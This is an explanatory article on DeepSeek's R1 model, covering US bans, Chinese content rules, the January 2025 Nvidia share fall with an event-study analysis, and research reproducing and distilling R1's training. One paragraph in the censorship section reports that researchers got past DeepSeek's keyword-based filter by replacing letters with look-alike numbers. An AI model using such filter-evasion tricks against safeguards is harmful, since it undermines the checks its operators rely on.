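The United States has tightened its restrictions on DeepSeek since 2025. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and barred them from buying more, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the underlying order to late July, so agencies may have had it for almost three months before the public learned of it.

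This order also covers software that other companies build on DeepSeek's models. The argument that data will end up in China is strong for the app but weak for a copy of R1 on an American company's servers, because that copy need not send anything to DeepSeek. The department also argued that the models themselves may contain malware or security flaws. That concern would apply to any copy, but the department described it as a possibility rather than something it had found.

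### Chinese rules and the censorship users saw

In China the app falls under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content such as calls to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

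China's rules on generative AI do not mention open weights. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so publishing weights does not obviously count as providing a service. A company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China is providing a service and must meet the requirements itself. On 20 January DeepSeek published R1's weights and also offered the model through its website, app and API. The rules clearly applied to the website, app and API, but it is less clear whether they applied to the weights.

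Users abroad soon saw the effects of the content rules on DeepSeek, whose filter includes a standard on following local laws. According to Tech.co, when a BBC reporter asked the app what happened in Tiananmen Square, it replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." On other sensitive subjects, such as the persecution of Uyghurs, users sometimes watched the app begin a full answer, then erase it and suggest talking about something else.

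Some researchers got around the restrictions in January by asking the model to replace certain letters with similar-looking numbers. The filter starts by looking for keywords, which would explain why the trick worked. People who downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves avoided the filter, but some political slant remained because DeepSeek had trained it into the model.

In April 2025, a US House committee reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of responses to suit the Chinese Communist Party, according to Radio Free Asia. The figure makes sense only for politically sensitive questions, not for ordinary conversations about homework or code. The committee's examples concerned democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights in China.

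The Chinese measures did not require DeepSeek to censor answers for a reporter in London. DeepSeek may have applied one policy everywhere because that was simpler, or because a Chinese company had little to gain from giving foreigners answers it could not give users in China.

### Later use

The app kept growing after January, mostly in China. The Chinese data company QuestMobile counted more than 110 million downloads within a month of launch. Appfigures' estimate of about 3 million at the end of January is not directly comparable, because it covers only Apple's and Google's stores, and most Chinese Android users get their apps elsewhere.

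Regular use was more modest in at least one country where the app had made headlines. South Korea's regulator reported 50,000 daily users, about one in a thousand of the population.

DeepSeek also lost its lead in China. By August 2025, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had about 157 million monthly users to DeepSeek's 143 million, according to QuestMobile.

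## The stock market fall of 27 January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, the day DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's US store, shares fell by 17% in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. By then R1 had been public for a week and V3, the cheap model it was built on, for a month.

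### What fell and what rose

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares closing prices on Friday 24 January with those on Monday 27 January. The table shows some of its figures.

| Share or index | What it covers | Change, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0 |
| SOX | Semiconductor companies | −9.1 |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | −4.2 |
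| Nasdaq 100 | Large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, many in technology | −3.0 |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −2.1 |
| S&P 500 | 500 large US companies | −1.5 |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | +0.2 |
| Tencent | Chinese internet company | +1.4 |
| Meta | Facebook's parent company | +1.9 |
| Alibaba | Chinese internet company and developer of Qwen | +2.9 |

Shares in other chip companies fell nearly as much as Nvidia's. Fortune (2025) reported falls of more than 19% for Broadcom, another chip designer, and more than 15% for TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Those figures may be from before the market closed, so the losses at the close could have been smaller.

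Shares in power companies fell because investors had expected data centres to buy a great deal of electricity, as Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium* explains. Vistra, a Texas power producer, lost about 28%, and Constellation Energy, which runs nuclear plants, lost about 21%. Shares in Australian data-centre operators and uranium miners also fell. But a broad index of US shares fell only 1.45%, according to *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025).

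Most of the companies whose shares fell sharply sold things that AI developers buy. Meta, whose shares rose, spends heavily on chips to run AI in its own products, so cheaper AI could save it money.

Published figures for Nvidia's loss range from $589 billion to a rounded $600 billion. The shares closed at $142.62 on Friday. Barchart gives Monday's close as $118.58, which matches the 16.86% fall and $589 billion loss in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), assuming Nvidia had about 24.5 billion shares. Taboga's figure of 17.0%, based on price data from LSEG, implies a slightly lower close of around $118.40 and a loss of about $593 billion. California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* gives $593.7 billion. The $589 billion figure is probably based on a price from just before the official close, so $593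 billion is the better estimate.

The previous record was also Nvidia's, a loss of $279 billion in September 2024, according to The Edge Singapore. Its shares fell only 9% that day. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion before the January fall, so a bad day for its shares could easily set a record in dollars. In percentage terms, the fall on 27 January was only its worst since March 2020.

### Why it took a week

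DeepSeek released R1 on a US public holiday, when the stock exchanges were closed, but traders had four full days to react before the weekend. Nvidia's shares rose about 7% over the first three, probably in part because OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on Tuesday 21 January. The shares fell 3% on Friday. According to standard financial theory, prices quickly absorb public information, and by that measure the reaction to R1 was late.

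Specialists had noticed R1 immediately. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of posts on a social network, puts the peak of mainstream attention a week later, on 27 January. It takes that date from the app rankings, the market fall and the press coverage rather than from its own data, so the date is not independent evidence of when the public noticed R1.

The app's climb to the top of the chart fits the timing of the fall well. At most, it led investors who had ignored R1 to look at it, because a chart position contains no information about how many chips anyone will buy.

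Commentary over the weekend may have had the same effect. On Saturday, Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge-fund analyst, published a long essay arguing that Nvidia's shares were overpriced, citing DeepSeek's efficiency as one reason. On Sunday, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Exchanges were closed, so worried investors all had to wait until Monday to sell. Investors also had some outside confirmation of DeepSeek's claims, because R1 had ranked level with o1 on Chatbot Arena on Friday. Taboga, drawing on market commentary, describes a delayed reaction that came after adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. The app's rise and the commentary happened over the same weekend, so their effects are very hard to separate.

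Most newspapers attributed the fall to the cost figure. Barchart cited fears that a model costing under $6 million would reduce demand for Nvidia's most expensive chips. Yet DeepSeek had published that figure for V3 on 26 December, and Nvidia's shares closed at a record high on 6 January, so the figure alone clearly did not frighten investors. It may have mattered more to them once DeepSeek had a model on a par with o1. R1's API price was also new information. It was about a twenty-seventh of the $60 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for o1-preview.

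The pattern of gains and losses supports the cost explanation. Chipmakers and power companies fell most, as expected if investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Meta did not fall, although it was spending billions on competing models and should have fallen if investors had mainly feared that American companies would lose the AI race to China.

Taboga compares the fall with July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier in both capability and price. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5%, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%, and rival Chinese AI companies fell the most. Other news affected both periods, including a war in the second, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

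Crowded positions could explain why the fall was so large. When many investors have made the same bet and change their minds, there are many sellers and few buyers. Nvidia had gained nearly $3 trillion in value over three years, according to Fortune, and anyone with a fund tracking the S&P 500 owned some of it. The shares rose about 9% on Tuesday, recovering more than two-fifths of the loss. Some of Monday's selling may have been panic, or investors may have reconsidered overnight. Direct evidence would require records of who sold and why.

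Without those records, the most plausible account is that cost determined which shares fell, and that they fell on that Monday because attention to R1 had risen suddenly over the weekend.

### Measuring the fall with an event study

Shares move every day for all sorts of reasons. Economists use an event study to estimate how much of a movement was unusual. They predict what the share would have done given the movement of the whole market, then subtract the prediction from what happened. The difference is the abnormal return:

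$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here R is the share's actual return, R_m is the market's return, and α is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Over one day, α is close enough to zero to ignore. Beta, β, measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. Economists estimate it from an earlier period, often several months long. When the market rises or falls 1%, a share with a beta of 2 typically moves 2% in the same direction.

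Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia's beta was 2. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, so the predicted return was 2 × −1.5%, or −3.0%. Nvidia's actual return was −17.0%, which leaves an abnormal return of −14.0%, a loss of about $490 billion in market value. Other betas give similar abnormal returns, −15.5% for a beta of 1 and −12.5% for a beta of 3.

Economists judge whether an abnormal return could be due to chance by comparing it with the share's normal variation. If Nvidia's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points on ordinary days, an abnormal return of −14.0% would be more than four and a half standard deviations from zero. Something exceptional happened to Nvidia that day, but this calculation doesn't show the cause.

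Nvidia made up roughly 6.5% of the S&P 500, so its own fall took about 1.1 points off the index (6.5% of 17.0), out of a total fall of 1.5. The other companies together lost only about 0.4%. Using that as the market's return, with the same beta, gives a predicted return of −0.8% and an abnormal return of −16.2%. The usual method attributes part of Nvidia's fall to a market decline that Nvidia largely caused, and so underestimates the event's effect. Removing Nvidia from the index only partly corrects this, because Broadcom and the power companies were also in the index and fell on the same news.

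The estimated effect of R1 on Nvidia's share price depends far more on the dates chosen than on the beta. In the first three trading days after R1's release, Nvidia rose about 7% and the S&P 500 about 2%. With a beta of 2, that is an abnormal return of roughly +3%. An economist who looked only at those days would conclude that R1 had been mildly good for Nvidia.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) awkwardly lists R1 twice in its calendar of AI releases, on 20 January and again on 27 January, which it labels "market recognition". The second date is open to the objection that researchers who choose a day because prices fell sharply on it are bound to find a sharp fall.

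That study covers 29 release dates from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each date, it sorts US companies by their exposure to AI over the previous 13 weeks and compares how the most and least exposed performed over a few trading days. On average, the most exposed companies did better. This average is little evidence about R1 in particular, but new models have usually been good news for companies tied to AI, so Nvidia's fall was unusual.

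Taboga's study is specifically about R1 and does not adjust for the market. It covers one day of trading, from Friday's close to Monday's, so it leaves out Nvidia's 3% loss on Friday. Taboga also warns that companies were reporting quarterly results at the time, and that other news could have made the fall larger or smaller than R1's own effect. He therefore does not treat his figures even as an upper limit on that effect.

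Studies that adjust for market movements find effects in the same direction as the raw figures. Chip suppliers and AI developers had negative abnormal returns, while companies well placed to use generative AI gained relative to others. An open model threatens competitors' sales but gives other companies a cheap input.

### What a share price measures

A share's price depends on the profits that investors expect the company to make, in the distant future as well as next year. A simple model treats the payments to shareholders as growing at a constant rate forever:

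$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

D is next year's payment, r is the annual return investors demand, and g is the growth rate they expect. If r is 10% and g is 7%, the price is about 33 times D. A drop in expected growth from 7% to about 6.4% is enough to cut the price by 17%.

Investors could therefore cut Nvidia's market value by $593 billion without believing that its business had changed dramatically. They might have lowered their forecasts slightly, or become less certain of them and demanded a higher return for the risk.

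The fall is good evidence that many investors changed their expectations about Nvidia's profits. R1's weights were the same as on the previous Friday, so the fall is not evidence that AI became more capable that Monday. A more capable model is also not necessarily bad for Nvidia, because people may buy more chips to run it.

The fall also doesn't measure harm to the public. Shareholders, including people with pensions, did lose money on paper. But if Nvidia's customers could get the same AI with fewer chips, much of what Nvidia lost would be a saving for them. And a release that helped someone commit a serious crime might not move any share price.

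### Fewer chips, or more?

Investors disagreed about what cheap models would do to demand for chips. Technology companies had planned to buy huge numbers of chips because they assumed advanced AI needed them. Pessimists argued that if DeepSeek could train and run a model like o1 with far fewer, those plans were too large and Nvidia's future sales would suffer.

The optimists replied that people would use much more AI if it were cheaper. They cited the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because they were worth installing in places where the old ones had cost too much to run. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" as the sell-off began.

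Whether the paradox applies depends on how strongly people respond to the price. Let c be the computing that each task requires, and suppose the price of a task falls in proportion to c. If ε is the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%), total computing changes as follows:

$$C \propto c^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

If each task comes to need a tenth of the computing and the elasticity is 0.5, people do about three times as many tasks, and total computing falls to around 32% of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, they do about 32 times as many, and total computing more than triples. At exactly 1, total computing stays the same. Nobody knew the elasticity for AI in January 2025, so both sides were guessing at it.

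The optimists could also point to how R1 works. It is cheap per token but writes thousands of tokens before answering, so a shift from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models increases the computing used for each question. Nvidia, which had an obvious interest in this argument, made it in its response to the fall. It praised R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", meaning that a model gives better answers when it uses more computing to produce them.

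The biggest buyers might also react to competition by spending more. Srini Pajjuri, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought DeepSeek could "drive even more urgency" among companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Nightly's *DeepSeek*. These companies had access to large numbers of chips and could use that advantage against cheaper rivals.

### What happened to demand

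The big technology companies did not cut their spending plans. Meta had said on 24 January that it would invest $60–65 billion in 2025, mostly in AI infrastructure, and it kept to that plan after the fall. In early February, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion. Companies can't redraw such budgets in a week, so these announcements are weak evidence of how R1 affected their plans. Alphabet's later increases, to $85 billion in July and more than $90 billion in October, are stronger evidence because the company had had plenty of time to study R1 by then.

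Nvidia's sales kept growing too. Taboga puts its revenue at $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion for the same months a year later. According to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026), revenue and profit both more than doubled from a year earlier in the next quarter, and Nvidia forecast 70% growth for its next financial year, when analysts had expected 45%.

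AI use grew even faster. Taboga estimates the number of tokens processed each week through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from four US companies, trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 |

The share of traffic going to the four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) fell from 64% to 23%, but their closed models processed nearly 40 times as many tokens as before. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and some of its growth must come from its own rising popularity, so the total is a poor guide to the industry. The figures are better evidence that cheap open models could take most of a market without shrinking the business of the expensive ones.

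Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice". The evidence goes against the pessimists of January 2025, who expected demand for chips to weaken, but it is less conclusive about the Jevons paradox, which holds that efficiency itself raises consumption. Other changes also raised the use of AI in the same period. Models became much better, and developers began to run them as agents that use enormous numbers of tokens on long tasks. Demand might have grown nearly as fast if DeepSeek had never released R1.

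### Nvidia's value since then

Nvidia's shares fell again in spring 2025, when the US announced new tariffs, but passed their earlier record that June. By October 2026, Nvidia was close to becoming the first company worth $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Its share price had doubled since the close on 27 January 2025.

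Nvidia's next collapse came in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned while the board was investigating whether he had compromised national security or revealed company secrets. It had little to do with cheap models. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) reports that the shares fell 14% on 20 November, reducing the company's value to $3.03 trillion. That was below its value on the eve of the DeepSeek fall, but the day's loss of about $490 billion was smaller than the one in January 2025.

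Investors had already begun to doubt that demand for AI would last, and excellent quarterly results three days before that 14% fall had not reassured them. In January 2025 they feared that AI companies would not need so many chips, whereas now they ask whether those companies will earn enough to pay for them. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia fell another 7.8% on 4 December, partly because of reports that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

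The largest movement came between those two falls, on 23 November, when Nvidia announced that it had reinstated Huang and its shares rose 31.5%, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) put the gain at about $1 trillion, far more than Nvidia had lost over DeepSeek. The news concerned who would run the company, not what any AI model could do.

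## Reproductions and models built from R1

Newspapers soon reported that other people had copied R1, in one case for $30. They used the word "copied" for three different activities, which depended on different parts of what DeepSeek had published:

- Some teams repeated the training method on another model. They needed DeepSeek's paper, a base model with open weights, questions with checkable answers and training software. They did not need R1 itself.
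- Some trained models on R1's outputs. They needed R1's full reasoning traces and permission to use them, which DeepSeek's licence and user agreement gave. The traces could come from the API or from a downloaded copy.
- Some modified weights that DeepSeek had published. They needed the weights and the licence, and could ignore the paper.

The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that researchers in Berkeley claimed to have replicated the R1 model. Jiayi Pan, the PhD student who led the work, had made a narrower claim: "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game". His team had tried the method on a far smaller model and one kind of puzzle.

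### Repeating the method

Most of what was needed to reproduce R1 was public before January 2025. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models were free to download. The R1 paper added the finding that large-scale reinforcement learning with a simple reward for correct answers was enough to make a base model reason. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, there had been rumours that OpenAI trained o1 in a similar way, but it wasn't clear how that worked.

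Pan's team announced its project, TinyZero, on 24 January. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as using 4, 6 and 25 to make 106 (4 × 25 + 6). A program can check any answer instantly, so the puzzle suits a rule-based reward. The team trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion parameters for under $30. This model learned to try combinations, check them and revise, while one with 0.5 billion parameters only guessed.

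A day later, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) published a more demanding test, in which it trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 competition problems. The model's score on AIME 2024 doubled, from 16.7% to 33.3%. The team used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, so GRPO was not essential. DeepSeek's attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model had failed, probably because that model was much weaker at mathematics before training.

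The same HKUST team followed up in March with *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which covered ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families and rewarded only correct answers. DeepSeek had also rewarded R1-Zero for using the right format, but the team found that a strict format rule discouraged weaker models from exploring.

The table lists the main attempts.

| Project | Date in 2025 | Starting model | Training questions | AIME 2024, % |
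| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyZero | 24 January | Qwen2.5, 3B | Number puzzles | Not applicable |
| HKUST's first model | 25 January | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 8,000 | 33.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 10 February | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5B | About 40,000 | 43.1 |
| DAPO | 17 March | Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000 | 50 |
| Oat-Zero | 21 March | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | MATH, three hardest levels | 43.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 24 March | Ten models, 0.5B to 32B | About 8,000 per model | Varied by model |

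DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project, took about 3,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or roughly $4,500. Its starting model had already been trained on R1's traces, so it doesn't test the method in isolation. Oat-Zero took 27 hours on eight A100s, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent.

Small differences between these scores mean little, since 33.3% is ten correct answers out of 30 and 43.3% is thirteen. DAPO's figure is more reliable because it averages 32 attempts at the whole exam.

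### What the recipe left out

DeepSeek did not release its training code or data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, describes R1-Zero's training questions as coming from "unknown sources". Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the missing parts in public, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025) reported on 28 January.

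*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives the best measure of how much was missing from the R1 paper. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek had used in a smaller experiment that reached 47% on AIME 2024. Their first run with plain GRPO scored 30%. Other teams had also struggled to match DeepSeek's results, and the researchers suspected that the R1 paper omitted critical details. They closed the gap by adding changes one after another.

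| Training setup | AIME 2024, % |
| --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| + Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| + Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| + Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The changes to length are meant to avoid punishing a model that is reasoning soundly but reaches the maximum length before it finishes, since that would discourage sound reasoning.

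To let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, the researchers raised GRPO's cap on the relative increase in a token's probability in one update from the usual 20% to 28%. Under the 20% cap, a token with a probability of 1% can reach only 1.2%, while one at 90% can reach 100%. The model therefore increasingly favors tokens that were already likely, and its answers to a question become nearly identical.

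DeepSeek used a far looser cap, with an ε of 10. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls this setting crucial because a low value makes the model worse, but the January paper didn't give the value. Outsiders had to rediscover part of the solution in March, six months before DeepSeek published its own.

The last change brought the largest gain, eight points. As the model improves, more of its questions become too easy for it to learn from, so the researchers replaced these until each batch contained only useful ones. The order of the changes may have affected how much each seemed to contribute.

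They also had a language model rewrite problems to have whole-number answers, because a marking program may fail to recognise a correct formula written in an unexpected way. In one example, the original answer was 11 − 2√6, which has the form k − m√n. The answer to the rewritten problem is k + m + n, which is 19.

The finished system beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run in half as many training steps. The researchers published their code and data, so from 17 March other teams had a complete, working recipe for training models of that size, at least in mathematics.

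### Training on R1's outputs

DeepSeek was the first to train other models on R1's outputs. It made the six distilled models by training each on its roughly 800,000 samples two or three times over. Hugging Face later tested these models independently and published its scores in *Open R1* (2025).

| Distilled model | Starting model | AIME 2024, DeepSeek's test | AIME 2024, Hugging Face's test | GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's test |
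| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 50.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 65.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

Hugging Face's scores are lower than DeepSeek's for four of the six models, by as much as seven points, but they support the same general conclusion. A 7-billion-parameter model that can run on a good laptop solved about half of the problems, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 9.3%. The starting model also matters, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did better at mathematics than the slightly larger Llama.

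Others soon published datasets of R1's reasoning traces. On 22 January, two days after the release, the start-up Bespoke Labs published Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of 17,000 questions with R1's reasoning and answers, along with models trained on it. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from early February, also lists OpenThoughts-114k, which has 114,000 examples in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and dolphin-r1, which combines R1's outputs with those of a Google model.

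Collecting traces from R1 was cheap. Its answers averaged about 6,000 tokens in the OpenThoughts data, so at DeepSeek's price of $2.19 per million output tokens, 17,000 answers cost about $220 and 800,000 cost about $10,500. Discarding wrong answers raises the cost, but a small company could easily afford it. Running R1 on one's own hardware was harder. The Open-R1 team found that two servers with eight H100 chips each could handle only eight requests at once, and switched to four servers.

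Open-R1 planned to recreate the distilled models first, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally the full training process. It published 220,000 mathematics traces on 10 February and 100,000 programming solutions on 11 March. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the programming set outperformed R1, which had generated the solutions, on problems from an international olympiad. On 26 May, the team released 350,000 checked traces and a model trained on them, and declared the first step complete.

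Hugging Face's Open R1 model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. This is effectively a tie, because Hugging Face had measured the same DeepSeek model at 50.8% in another test. Only the first step is marked complete in the project's public log. Open R1, the best-known open attempt to reproduce R1, therefore succeeded mainly at training a model on R1's outputs. DAPO got further in reproducing R1's reinforcement learning.

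### Projects that did not begin with R1

Two cheap reasoning models that people often credit to R1 did not depend on it. Researchers at Berkeley released Sky-T1 on 10 January 2025, ten days before R1, after training it for less than $450 on traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The s1 model, which appeared on 31 January, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Only a later version, s1.1, used R1's traces.

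Developers were therefore already distilling reasoning models before R1, but R1 was a better teacher. Bespoke Labs largely followed Sky-T1's recipe but replaced QwQ's traces with R1's. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3% for Sky-T1. The gap is only six problems on one exam, but the two projects are similar enough that most of it probably came from the change of teacher.

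### Changing the weights

Perplexity's R1 1776, which answers questions that DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid, is the best-known modification of the full model. Few teams could afford to retrain the model's 671 billion parameters, but storing them at lower precision was cheaper. By 27 January, the start-up Unsloth had used this method to shrink the files from 720 to 131 gigabytes. Its version still needed a powerful machine, but it could run without a data-centre server.

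The distilled models were much easier to change. DeepScaleR started from the smallest, and DeepCoder-14B, a programming model released in April, started from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both teams applied further reinforcement learning, so they combined all three routes, using DeepSeek's weights, the R1 outputs those weights had been trained on, and a version of DeepSeek's method.

Developers also built on DeepSeek's V3. Hugging Face reports that Cogito v2.1, which the American company Deep Cogito released in November 2025 as the leading US open-weight model, was a modified V3. It is an example of DeepSeek's wider influence rather than R1's.

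### The "aha moment"

Many of the teams repeating R1-Zero's training were looking for the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in the R1 paper. DeepSeek showed an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on an equation with nested square roots. Partway through, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had taught itself to rethink, and called it an aha moment for the researchers too.

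Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked whether R1-Zero's self-reflection was new. Earlier critics had found words of self-reflection in Qwen's base models, but nobody had tested V3's base model, which became R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 competition problems and found that it already produced a fair number of self-reflective passages, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

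Their explanation fits what DeepSeek later disclosed about V3's training data. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this data included a large volume of reasoning traces, and describes reinforcement learning as picking out the best of the solutions the base model could already produce.

DeepSeek's word counts showed that reinforcement learning made self-checking much more common. Liu and colleagues also found more self-reflection in R1-Zero than in its base model, but answers containing it were not necessarily more accurate, since a model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake.

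Some evidence supports DeepSeek's account. *DAPO* reports almost no checking or backtracking early in training and clear examples later, though it gives only a couple of cases. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used GPT-4o to look for four behaviours, including backtracking and verification, instead of relying only on keywords. It found that verification emerged in small models outside the Qwen family, but that longer answers did not always come with more verification.

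The evidence supports a modest version of DeepSeek's claim, that training turned an occasional habit into a regular one. In some models, the habit was so rare before training that it seemed absent. There is much less evidence for the sudden insight that the name "aha moment" suggests.

### Why the answers grew longer

DeepSeek took the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign of the model learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues found a less flattering possible cause in GRPO itself. The standard version divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer:

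$$\text{push on each token} \propto \frac{A_i}{\text{length of answer } i}$$

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58. If one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000, each token of the longer answer is discouraged a tenth as much as each token of the shorter one, so over many updates the model's wrong answers tend to become longer. The effect is reversed for correct answers, because shorter ones get more encouragement per token.

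GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With 16 sampled answers per question, a question answered correctly once gets about twice the weight of one answered correctly eight times.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, called the result Dr. GRPO, and compared it with the original GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under both methods, answers grew at first as the model improved. Under GRPO they kept growing after progress had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Part of the growth is therefore probably useful reasoning and part waste. Without DeepSeek's training code, it is hard to say how much of R1-Zero's growth was waste.

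The same study found a reason to distrust some of the gains in the smaller reproductions. Researchers normally wrap each question in a template that tells the model how to respond. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests with no template, but 0.0% with the one DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning that starts from that template can appear to create an ability when it is mostly restoring one the model already had. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had trained these Qwen models on question-and-answer text, so the models already behaved somewhat like assistants.

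Reinforcement learning barely improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which lacked that preparation, until researchers trained it on more mathematical text. Most early reproductions used Qwen, so they provide less evidence that the method works on any base model than their number suggests.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A more general version of the dispute is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

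$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Training can make a model far more useful while slightly narrowing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, then after training solve A 90% of the time and never solve B. Its average score with one attempt per problem would rise from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only A.

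Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, including the SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and DAPO models. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, by nearly 30 points in some cases, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

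A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to most of these problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass all the tests.

Six reinforcement learning methods, including PPO and GRPO, left trained models about equally far below what their base models could reach with 256 attempts. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen stayed well above its base model however many attempts both were given. Distillation can train a student on a teacher model's solutions that the student would not have found, whereas this kind of reinforcement learning can only reward what the student produces.

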